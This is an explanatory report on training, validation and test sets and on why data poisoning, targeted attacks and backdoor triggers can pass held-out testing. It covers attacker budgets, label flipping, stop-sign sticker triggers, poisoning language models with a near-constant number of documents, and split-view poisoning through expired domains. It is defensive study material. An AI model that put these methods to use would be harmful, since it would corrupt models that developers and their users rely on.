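# Training, validation and test sets, and how poisoned training data can escape them

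## How labelled data are divided into training, validation and test sets

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples labelled with the right answers. Developers divide these examples into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose among versions of the model, and the test set to measure the version they choose. The division is meant to catch an unintended failure, in which a model does very well on the data it learned from and badly on other data. It gives much weaker protection against data poisoning, in which someone adds or alters training examples to change how the trained model behaves.

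### Learning from labelled examples

A labelled example is an input paired with a label. For a program that reads handwritten digits, the input is a small grey picture of a digit and the label is the numeral the writer meant, from 0 to 9. A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of the possible labels. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A small classifier might have a few thousand of them, and a large language model might have many billions.

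Training is a search for parameter values that make the classifier's answers agree with the labels. A loss function $\ell$ measures the disagreement on one example. It is small when the classifier confidently gives the right label and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. The training loss is the average over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

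where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $f(x_i)$ the classifier's answer. The usual procedure takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the loss on the batch falls, nudges them all slightly, and goes on to the next batch, many thousands of times over.

The developers already have the labels of the training pictures, so they gain nothing from a program that can read only those. They want a low average loss on pictures that nobody has labelled yet, but they cannot compute that average directly. The training loss is a poor substitute for it. For example, a classifier could store 8,000 training pictures with their labels, look up every input, and answer "0" when it finds no exact match. It would score 100% on the training pictures, but it would be right on only about one in ten new pictures, because it would always answer "0".

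The *Generalization* chapter of the free online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* makes the same point with two students. Ellie memorises the answers to past exams, while Irene remembers less but picks up the patterns and gets 90% right. Ellie scores higher if the exam reuses old questions. If the questions are new, Irene may still get 90%, and Ellie may be unable to answer any. Fitting the training examples more closely than the pattern behind them is called overfitting.

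Ordinary neural networks can memorise their training data, as the lookup table does. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and, depending on the training options, between 86% and 89% on the test photographs. When they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again, it still reached 100% on the training set but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. Someone who saw only the training scores could not have told the two networks apart.

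A perfect training score is not a bad sign in itself. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 in which researchers trained larger and larger networks on digits and on CIFAR-10. The test error kept falling even after the networks were big enough to make no training errors.

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and the test error rose gradually with the share of wrong labels. A network can therefore learn the general pattern from the correctly labelled examples while memorising the exceptions, which an attacker can exploit by supplying those exceptions.

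### What each set is for

Developers can't tell from the training score how well a model will do on new examples, so they keep some labelled examples out of training. With 10,000 labelled digits, they might use 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. There is no fixed rule for the proportions.

The developers use the training set to fit the network's parameters and the validation set to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of the network, how much each training step changes the parameters, and how long to train. They train one classifier for each combination of settings on the same 8,000 pictures, score every classifier on the 1,000 validation pictures, and keep the best. They also use the validation set to decide when to stop training. If the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss is still falling, they go back to the version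 from just before the rise, which is called early stopping. They run the chosen classifier on the test set only after they have made all these choices.

The winner's validation score tends to overstate its accuracy, because the developers chose it for that score. Suppose that 20 classifiers would each get exactly 95% of all future digits right. On 1,000 validation pictures, each would get about 950 right, give or take seven or so. If their errors were independent, the highest score among the 20 would typically be about 963. The developers would pick that classifier and report 96.3%, although it is no better than the other 19. Testing the winner on a fresh set of pictures avoids this bias, because those pictures played no part in the choice.

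The measured effect of choosing a model's settings by test score varies a good deal. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five tasks. In each run they drew 30 random combinations of settings, picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two on the test set. On CIFAR-10, the winner picked by test score looked better by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, depending on the type of network. On three small language tasks, the gap ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points. When they used test scores to choose the settings for every type of network, the ranking hardly changed, and the same type came first on all five tasks. They acknowledge that a developer who studies each test result before deciding what to try next, instead of drawing settings at random, could overfit the test set further.

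Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found larger effects on 2,047 tabular datasets. Roth measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Picking the best of ten configurations on the test set raised the AUC by 0.040 on average. This may overstate the bias from selecting on the test set, because the comparison was with a configuration picked blindly, and some configurations really are better than others. Picking the best of ten random seeds isolates the bias better, because the differences between seeds are nearly all luck. This raised the AUC by 0.137 on samples of 50 rows but by only 0.005 on samples of 10,000, though the largest samples came from a smaller group of datasets.

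The theoretical results are less encouraging. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if an analyst fixes $k$ models in advance and scores them all on $n$ test examples, the error of the scores is at most of the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, so scoring even a thousand models adds little error. If the analyst designs each new model after seeing earlier test scores, the worst case is exponentially worse in $k$, and the bound guarantees nothing once $k$ reaches $n$.

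*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that public test sets have held up better under heavy reuse than this would suggest. When researchers collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection) using the original procedures, existing models lost 3 to 15% of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet set. Roth takes the ImageNet drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores. Fregonara and colleagues attribute both drops mostly to differences between the old and new pictures. The second explanation seems better, because models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, which we would not expect if the earlier gains had come from overfitting.

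### Splitting, cross-validation and leakage

Developers normally shuffle the examples before dividing them into sets. Without the shuffle, a file of digits sorted from zero to nine would give a training set with no nines.

When examples are scarce, setting 1,000 aside for validation takes away data the model needs for training. $K$-fold cross-validation avoids this by rotating which examples are used for validation. The developers keep the test set aside and divide the remaining 9,000 digits into, say, five folds of 1,800. They train on four folds and score on the fifth, repeat this until each fold has been used once for scoring, and average the five results. This requires five training runs for each combination of settings. If they have too few examples to set aside a test set either, they can nest the procedure, with an outer rotation that holds out one fold at a time as the test set and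 an inner rotation that chooses the settings using the remaining folds.

Cross-validation economises on data; it does not make a score safe to choose by and then report. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) makes this explicit for an analyst who first picks promising variables and then scores the final classifier on the same examples. The five scores also look more independent than they are, because the five training sets overlap. (In Roth's experiments the usual 95% interval computed from them contained the separately measured value only about 55% of the time.)

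A random split can also fail if the collection contains two copies of a picture. One may land in the training set and the other in the test set, and the classifier can then answer from memory. This is a form of leakage, which means that information about the held-out examples gets into training. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for copies in CIFAR-10 and its sister set CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They used a trained network to find the most similar training picture for each test picture, then inspected the pairs by eye. They found duplicates for 3.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and 10% of the CIFAR-100 ones, mostly in the training sets. Few were exact copies, and a search for identical pixels would have missed the rest, most of which were the same shot with different colours, cropping or scale.

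One standard network had an error rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 test pictures that had duplicates in the training set, compared with 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9% and 26.1%. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures, the error rates of the six networks they tried rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, but their ranking barely changed.

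Near-duplicates in the training set can also hurt a model's accuracy. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) reports overlap between training and held-out pictures in every dataset where the two were compared. In ImageNet, many of the near-identical pairs had different labels in the training and held-out sets. Two standard networks classified about 96% of the held-out duplicates correctly when the labels agreed, but only 31 to 32% when they disagreed. Their accuracy on the whole set was above 80%. Pictures given two labels are probably also ambiguous, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that a single training example with an unexpected label can influence a model's answer on a very similar input.

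Duplicates inflate test scores more for some methods than for others. Roth added copies of test rows to the training data and found the smallest effect with naive Bayes, which keeps only summary statistics for each class, and the largest with unrestricted decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly.

Leakage can occur even when no example appears in both the training and test sets. Two pictures of a 7 by the same writer share that writer's habits, so a classifier tested on writers from its training set will score better than it would on new ones. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) treats this as the most relevant form of leakage for systems that recognise people's movements. The remedy is to split the data by person, so that all of one writer's examples go into the same set. Leakage is common in published science. By Roth's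 account, the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers in 17 fields with results that leakage had invalidated, and their running list has since grown to 648.

### The assumption of one shared distribution

All of this relies on the assumption that every example in all three sets, and every input the classifier will receive later, is drawn independently from the same distribution. A distribution here is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label. Statisticians call such examples i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". *Generalization*, a set of Boston University course notes, calls this assumption the contract of supervised learning. *Dive into Deep Learning* says that without it, or some weaker substitute, we can't conclude anything about new data.

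Duplicates and shared writers break the independence between the sets. A test score can also mislead when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was tested on. If the digit reader is trained and tested on American envelopes and then used in a country where people cross their sevens, its test score doesn't measure its accuracy there. A random split won't reveal changes over time, because it spreads old and new examples evenly over all the sets. Roth compared random splits with splits by date on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps and found that random splits inflated AUC by an average of 0.023.

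An attacker who poisons the data deliberately breaks the assumption by adding examples that are not drawn from the distribution. In the simplest case, these examples are only in the training set, while the test set and most future inputs remain ordinary.

### Two vocabularies and a legal definition

Some authors swap the words "validation" and "test", and others use one set for both jobs. Fregonara and colleagues note that the published code for several well-known image models prints results on ImageNet's validation split under the name "test". Dive into Deep Learning says that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies. Readers therefore have to check how the researchers used each set.

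The EU's AI Act defines these terms much as this report uses them. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, point 29 defines training data as data for training a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Validation data (point 30) are for evaluating the trained system and tuning "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process", among other things to prevent overfitting. The validation set can be a separate dataset or part of the training set, with a fixed or variable split (point 31). Testing data (point 32) provide "an independent evaluation" to confirm the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service.

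In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other points of Article 3 but left these definitions unchanged. It also postponed the duties that depend on them. From December 2027, or August 2028 where the system falls under EU product law, providers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and testing sets that meet specified quality criteria.

### Features, transfer learning and pretrained models

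A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list. The first layer receives the pixels, and the last gives one score per label. The lists in between are the network's internal features. Researchers often use the features from the second-to-last layer, because they are a compact description of the input that the last layer uses to score the labels. Two pictures can have similar features even when their pixels differ, so Barz and Denzler could find recoloured and shifted duplicates by comparing features.

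Training from scratch starts with random parameter values, so whatever the network can do comes from its own training set. In transfer learning, developers start with a network already trained on another, usually much larger, dataset. They may freeze its features and train only a new last layer, or they may fine-tune all the parameters on their own examples. This works with little data; Fregonara and colleagues, for example, had fewer than 2,800 labelled examples for one of their language tasks. But the finished model also depends on the earlier training data, which the developers may never have seen.

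Language models are trained the same way on a larger scale. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a far smaller collection, such as requests paired with good replies.

Benchmarks, which are fixed public collections of tasks with a scoring rule, serve as the test set. The idea is older than language models. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' web page for the book *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarizes the method as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the models on the test set. Recognizing handwritten digits was an early benchmark task, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports a best accuracy of about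 99.87% on the standard digit benchmark.

A pretrained model's training data come from the web and its test data from a separate benchmark, rather than from a random split of one dataset. The benchmark may itself be on the web, so the training data can include test examples. Ramos and colleagues looked for such overlap in LAION, a collection of some 400 million web images with captions. They found copies or near-copies of 4.6% of the held-out ImageNet pictures and 10.7% of those in another benchmark, OpenImages. A model pretrained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet pictures with a near-copy in LAION and 53.5% of the rest.

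## What a test score measures and what it leaves open

A test score is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Developers use it to estimate the model's accuracy over all the inputs it might receive. The estimate is usually good, but accuracy is an average, so a model can be wrong on particular inputs without measurably changing it.

### Accuracy as an average over a distribution

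Let $\mathcal{D}$ stand for the distribution of ordinary inputs and their labels. The true accuracy of a classifier $f$ is the probability that it gives the right label on a random draw:

$$a(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, so developers draw $n$ labelled examples from it and count the correct answers. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) explains that the resulting score is unbiased whatever the size of the test set, meaning that its average over all possible test sets equals the true value. The score on any one test set will be somewhat too high or too low.

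For a fixed classifier, each random test input is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability $a$. One toss has variance $a(1-a)$, and $n$ independent tosses have variance $n\,a(1-a)$. Dividing the count by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, so the standard deviation of the score, which statisticians call its standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a model's true accuracy is 0.95 and the test set has 10,000 inputs, the standard error of its score is about 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a score of 95% has an interval of roughly 94.6% to 95.4%. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is about 0.69 points and the interval is more than three times as wide. Halving the standard error takes four times as many inputs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing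 the standard error next to every score.

The formula is valid only for independent examples. Miller found that correcting for grouped questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test in which several questions refer to the same passage. The formula also needs a reasonable number of examples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars are too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, for example, the estimated standard error is zero, which is clearly too low. Small datasets are common. Eve and colleagues found that more than half of the most heavily used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, had under 1,000 examples. If a fifth of a 1,000-example dataset is set aside for testing, the 200 test examples give a standard error of about 1.5 points at 95% accuracy.

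We can know a network's average accuracy very precisely and still know little about its individual answers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs. Most of that variation came from the choice of test pictures. Jordan estimated that true accuracy varied by only about 0.03 points, and the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. But only 36% of these almost equally accurate networks got one particular test picture right, and 61% got another right.

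### How little a small affected region changes the score

Suppose for now that chance plays no part in training, so that a given training set always yields the same model. Let $f_c$ be the model that clean data would have produced and $f_p$ the one that the poisoned data did produce. The affected share is the probability that they disagree on an ordinary new input:

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f_p(x)\neq f_c(x)\big]$$

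The inputs on which they disagree form the affected region. Poisoning can change the true accuracy by at most $p$. To see why, write the change as an average over inputs, with $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal to 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise:

$$a(f_c)-a(f_p)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_c(x)=y\}-\mathbf{1}\{f_p(x)=y\}\big]$$

The clean and poisoned models give the same answer outside the affected region, so the two terms cancel there. Inside the region, their difference is 1, 0 or −1. Since the region has probability $p$, the average difference lies between $-p$ and $p$. Accuracy falls by the full $p$ only if the clean model is right and the poisoned one is wrong throughout the region.

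Two models with the same accuracy may disagree often. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove that the share of inputs on which two models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 95% accurate could therefore agree on every input, or they could make their mistakes on entirely different inputs and disagree 10% of the time.

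A random test input misses the affected region with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent test inputs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. If one ordinary input in 10,000 is affected, a test set of 10,000 misses the region with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. In that case the poisoned model and the clean one get the same score.

How many inputs would it take to hit the region at least once with 95% probability? The chance of missing must be no more than 0.05, so

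$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For one affected input in 10,000, this comes to about 30,000 test inputs.

But a hit looks like an ordinary error. A clean model with 95% accuracy already makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 test inputs. If the poisoned model makes 501, its score is 0.01 percentage points lower, a drop of about a twentieth of the standard error. Even if the developers knew the clean model's true accuracy $a$ exactly, they would need $1.96^2\,a(1-a)/p^2$ test inputs, about 18 million here, for a drop of $p$ to equal 1.96 standard errors. That is hundreds of times the 30,000 inputs that are enough to hit the region.

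### Why a good score is compatible with a successful attack

The argument has three premises:

1. The test set is an uncontaminated random sample of ordinary inputs, correctly labelled.
2. The affected share is small compared with the standard error of the score.
3. Training on poisoned data can yield a model that gives the attacker's answer where the attacker wants it and is otherwise almost as good as a clean model.

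So developers can't tell from the score whether they have the poisoned model or a clean one. If $np$ is much smaller than 1, the test set probably contains no affected input, in which case the two scores are identical. If $np$ is larger, the scores may differ, but by less than they would between two random test sets.

Assuming a clean test set favors the defender, because poisoned data can reach the held-out sets too. Even a clean test set gives only "heuristic guarantees" about how a model will perform on new data, according to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), by Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

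The share of inputs that poisoning affects isn't always small. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes "indiscriminate" poisoning, where the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. Berghoff and colleagues note that testing can catch this kind of attack because accuracy falls. This protects at least those developers who know roughly what accuracy to expect. It also gives an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed a reason to keep the affected share small.

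Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partly random labels make it plausible that training can produce such a selectively wrong model. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence. It reports an average success rate of 79% for one attack on single CIFAR-10 pictures, and states that such attacks leave "no footprint at the distribution level".

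### One input, a trigger or a group

A test score weights each kind of input by how often it ordinarily occurs, but the harm from an attack doesn't depend on that frequency. The attacker may care about only one input, such as a photograph of a particular person's face. A face recognition system is so unlikely to receive that photograph in ordinary use that a test set would contain it only by coincidence, but the attacker can submit it deliberately.

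If a trigger never occurs naturally and the poisoning changes nothing else, the affected share $p$ is exactly zero. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a model that reads ordinary signs correctly but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. If no sign in ordinary traffic has such a note, then $(1-p)^n=1$ for every $n$. The model could be wrong on every sign with a note and still have the same accuracy as a clean model on a test set of any size. The attacker creates the distribution that these inputs come from after the test.

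A tester who knew the trigger could stick notes on some test signs and see the failure at once. Guessing the trigger is hard because there are so many possible inputs. Berghoff and colleagues count $2^{6272}$ possible grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of a standard digit reader.

If the attack targets a small group of natural inputs, the test set will probably contain some of them. Suppose one traffic sign in 500 is a stop sign, and the attacker makes the model misread every stop sign. A test set of 10,000 signs contains about 20 stop signs. A clean model might misread one of them, while the poisoned model misreads all 20. This lowers the score by 0.19 percentage points, which is still less than one standard error. Anyone who scored stop signs separately would notice the problem immediately, but they would have to think of scoring that group.

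### Using a larger test set

Testing on more data can help developers detect an effect on a group like the stop signs. With a million test signs, the standard error falls to about 0.02 points, so a drop of 0.19 points is far too large to be chance. To recognize the drop, though, developers must know what a clean model would score.

Rarer inputs require much larger test sets. If one input in a million is affected, the developers need about three million labelled examples to have a 95% chance of including one, and the model's failure on it would look like an ordinary mistake. An attacker who knows the size of the test set can also target rarer inputs. Adding ordinary test data doesn't help detect a trigger that never occurs naturally.

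Cross-validation can also give developers a more precise estimate from the data they already have. In Eve and colleagues' experiments on real data, averaging over 20 random splits reduced noise as much as using a test set up to about 11 times larger. But the splits reuse the same examples, so if none of them is in the affected region, no split will put one in the test set. Each split also produces a new model, so the average describes the training procedure rather than the particular model the developers are going to release.

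### Inspecting individual errors

The developers could examine each error instead of counting them. This doesn't help if no test example falls in the affected region. If exactly one does, they have about 500 errors to examine, only one of which the attacker caused.

Even without tampering, many of a model's errors have no visible cause, such as a smudged digit or a wrong label. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a network repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and found that two runs disagreed on 2.6% of the correctly classified test pictures, so one untampered model gets a good many pictures wrong that another gets right. A strange answer to an easy picture is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

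Inspecting a model's errors works much better when they share a pattern. Twenty stop signs all misclassified as speed limit signs would be hard to attribute to chance. But an attack on a single target produces no such pattern, and a backdoor causes no errors in an ordinary test set because the trigger is absent.

### Comparing with a cleanly trained model

The most promising strategy is to train a second model on clean data and compare its answers with the suspect model's on each input. This needs no labels, so the developers can use far more inputs than they could label. If chance played no part in training, any disagreement would mean that something had changed the model. If the change affected one input in 10,000, testing about 30,000 unlabelled inputs would give a 95% chance of finding at least one affected input.

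Training a clean reference model requires data that the attacker could not have touched, enough of it to reach a similar accuracy, the same training procedure, and the means to run it. Developers who have all this could just release the reference model, so the comparison is mainly useful to people who lack one of these requirements. Cinà and colleagues describe users who have a dataset but too little computing power, so they hand the whole training process to an outside firm. These users can check the accuracy of the model they get back, but they can't easily train another one to compare it with.

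Training usually starts from random parameter values and goes through the examples in a random order, so two runs give different models even when nobody has tampered with either. The share of inputs on which the two models disagree is called "churn". *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) connects churn with earlier work on underspecification, where one training recipe produces many models that have nearly the same held-out accuracy but behave differently in use.

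Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured churn between runs on the same training data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, gave each run a different random resample of one training set. This is closer to the situation of a defender whose clean data differ from the suspect data. On nine chemistry datasets, two runs differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test items.

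| Task | Source | Accuracy | Share of inputs on which two honest runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 94.0% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 76.0% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 73.3% | 26.8% |
| Chemistry, lowest of nine datasets | Prastalo and Jablonka | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| Chemistry, highest of nine datasets | Prastalo and Jablonka | 71.8% | 21.8% |

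On both CIFAR sets the disagreement rate is close to the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found the same for several kinds of network on small pictures, even when both runs used the same training data. They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the runs, taken together, are well calibrated. Suppose 70% of runs call a certain kind of picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, and that 70% of these pictures are cats and the rest are dogs. Two random runs disagree with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$. A single run is wrong with probability $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7$, which is also 0.42. The match is worse on ImageNet, where the disagreement rate is 15.2% and the error rate is 24%.

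At the CIFAR-10 rate, a comparison on 10,000 inputs would find about 570 disagreements between unpoisoned models. An attack that affects one input in 10,000 would add about one more. Comparing the two models' scores doesn't solve this problem. When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises analysing the difference question by question, because this removes their shared noise. But with 570 disagreements, the standard error of the difference can still be as much as 0.24 percentage points, while the attack changes the score by 0.01.

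Bhojanapalli and colleagues eliminated the disagreement on ordinary processors by fixing the starting values and the order of the data. On graphics processors, which most developers use for training, a disagreement of 3.7% remained even with everything fixed. The clean reference must also use different data from the suspect model, because it has to leave out the poisoned examples. An earlier experiment found that changing a single bit of the starting parameters led to as much disagreement as a completely new random start. Jordan repeated it and confirmed the effect, although it depended on how long training lasted. Leaving out some training examples is a bigger change than one bit, so it would probably have the same effect.

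The bound on accuracy also needs restating when training is random, because a poisoned model and a clean one will disagree on some inputs by chance. Suppose that poisoning changes the odds of each answer only for inputs in a region of probability $p$. Then the accuracy averaged over many training runs changes by at most $p$, by the same reasoning as before. Any single run will also differ from that average by chance, which makes a small effect even harder to see.

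Developers with enough clean data and computing power can reduce the noise by training many reference models. They would then look for inputs on which nearly all the references agree with each other but not with the suspect model. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging the predictions of five models, each trained on its own resample, cut churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset. Using more reference models makes the comparison sharper and would help with a group of natural inputs, but no number of them can expose a trigger unless somebody includes an input that contains it.

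## What an attacker who controls part of the training data can do

Whether a poisoned model passes its test depends on what the attacker can change and what they want the model to do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST's) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its terms are the closest the field has to an official vocabulary.

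### Five properties of the attacker

The poisoning budget is the number of training examples the attacker may insert or alter. Researchers often state it as a share of the training set, and Cinà and colleagues call anything up to 10% small. But the count can matter more than the share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack hardly changed with the size of the dataset. In such cases, adding clean data reduces the attacker's share without weakening the attack much.

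An attacker who can only insert examples leaves all the clean ones in place, and these may counteract the poisoned ones. An attacker who can alter examples replaces clean examples with poisoned ones, but may have to keep the changes small to escape notice. In *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can change each pixel slightly or paste a small patch over part of a picture.

An attacker who controls the labels can easily change one prediction by inserting a few copies of the target with the wrong label, which the model will probably memorise. An attacker without this control has to use a clean-label attack. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a public collection but antivirus programs assign the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but they are hard to spot. Han and colleagues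 cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples produced by 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those with altered features and intact labels.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the training data, the type of model and its hyperparameters. In a black-box attack, they know almost nothing, though they may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. An attacker who can't see the real model can train a substitute on similar data, design poisoned examples that work on the substitute, and hope that they also work on the real one. Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks also require knowing the target in advance. Poisoned examples designed for one photograph of a stop sign can't be expected to work on another.

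Finally, some attackers can modify the inputs a model receives after it is deployed. Vassilev and colleagues call this "testing data control", where "testing data" means those inputs, not the held-out test set.

### How poisoning differs from adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker exploits weaknesses the model already has, without changing the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks evasion. They cite the real case of ID.me, an identity service that found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some using masks or deepfakes.

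A poisoner who wants to change the prediction for one photograph alters the training data and then submits the photograph unmodified, whereas an evasion attack alters only the photograph. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger to an input. Retraining on clean data would remove the backdoor but wouldn't prevent evasion, because models trained on clean data also have adversarial examples.

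### Four aims

Let $f_c$ and $f_p$ again be the clean and the poisoned model, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary inputs, and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants.

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy overall tries to make $\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[f_p(x)=y]$ as small as possible.

An attacker who wants to change one prediction picks a target $x_t$ whose correct label is not $y^*$. They want $f_p(x_t)=y^*$ and want $f_p$ and $f_c$ to agree on nearly every other input.

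To define a backdoor, write $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added. The attacker wants

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f_p(T(x))=y^*\;\big|\;y\neq y^*\big]$$

to be close to 1, and wants the two models to agree on nearly all inputs without the trigger. The condition $y\neq y^*$ leaves out inputs for which the attacker's label would be correct anyway. Researchers estimate this probability by adding the trigger to test inputs from the other classes, and report it as the attack success rate.

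An attacker who wants to harm one group picks a set $G$ of ordinary inputs, such as all stop signs or all loan applications from one town. They want the error rate $\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y\mid x\in G]$ to be high, with little change outside $G$.

In each case, the attacker may want the model to predict a particular wrong label or any wrong label. Cinà and colleagues call these variants error-specific and error-generic.

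The surveys describe fairly similar aims but name them differently. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks along seven dimensions, so the same attack has one name for its goal and another for its scope.

| Aim | Vassilev and colleagues | Cinà and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues: goal | Zhao and colleagues: scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | Availability | Indiscriminate | Untargeted | Broad |
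| Change one prediction | Targeted | Targeted | Targeted | Single instance |
| Plant a backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor | Backdoor | Single pattern |
| Harm one group | Targeted (subpopulation) | Targeted | Targeted | Single class, if the group is a class |

Classifying attacks on groups as "targeted" obscures how much easier they are to test for than attacks on a single input. Zhao and colleagues also list fairness attacks, which increase the disparities between groups of people, as a separate type. They use "objective" to mean what the attacker alters (labels, inputs or both), whereas other authors use it to mean the attacker's aim.

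Researchers also disagree about what counts as data poisoning. Cinà and colleagues include the case where a dishonest contractor carries out the whole training process. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to control over training data and have separate categories for control over the model or its source code. They also treat attacks designed on a substitute model as typical of the gray-box setting, while Cinà and colleagues classify them as black-box attacks.

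### How outsiders get data into a training set

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out because the attacker needs access to the training process. Their documented cases all involve systems that kept learning from what users sent in. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. In another case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

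A hired labeller chooses the labels but usually can't change the inputs, so the natural attack is to flip labels. One labeller can control a large share of the labels. If five people split 8,000 pictures equally, each labels 20% of them. Developers can limit this by having two people label each picture, at twice the cost.

People who publish material on the web may control the inputs but not the labels. Their share of any large collection is normally tiny, and they may not know which pages the developers will use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could get around this uncertainty.

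### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The maintainers of many large image collections distribute only lists of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user has to download the pictures. When a domain name expires because its owner stopped paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because later users see something different from what the maintainers saw.

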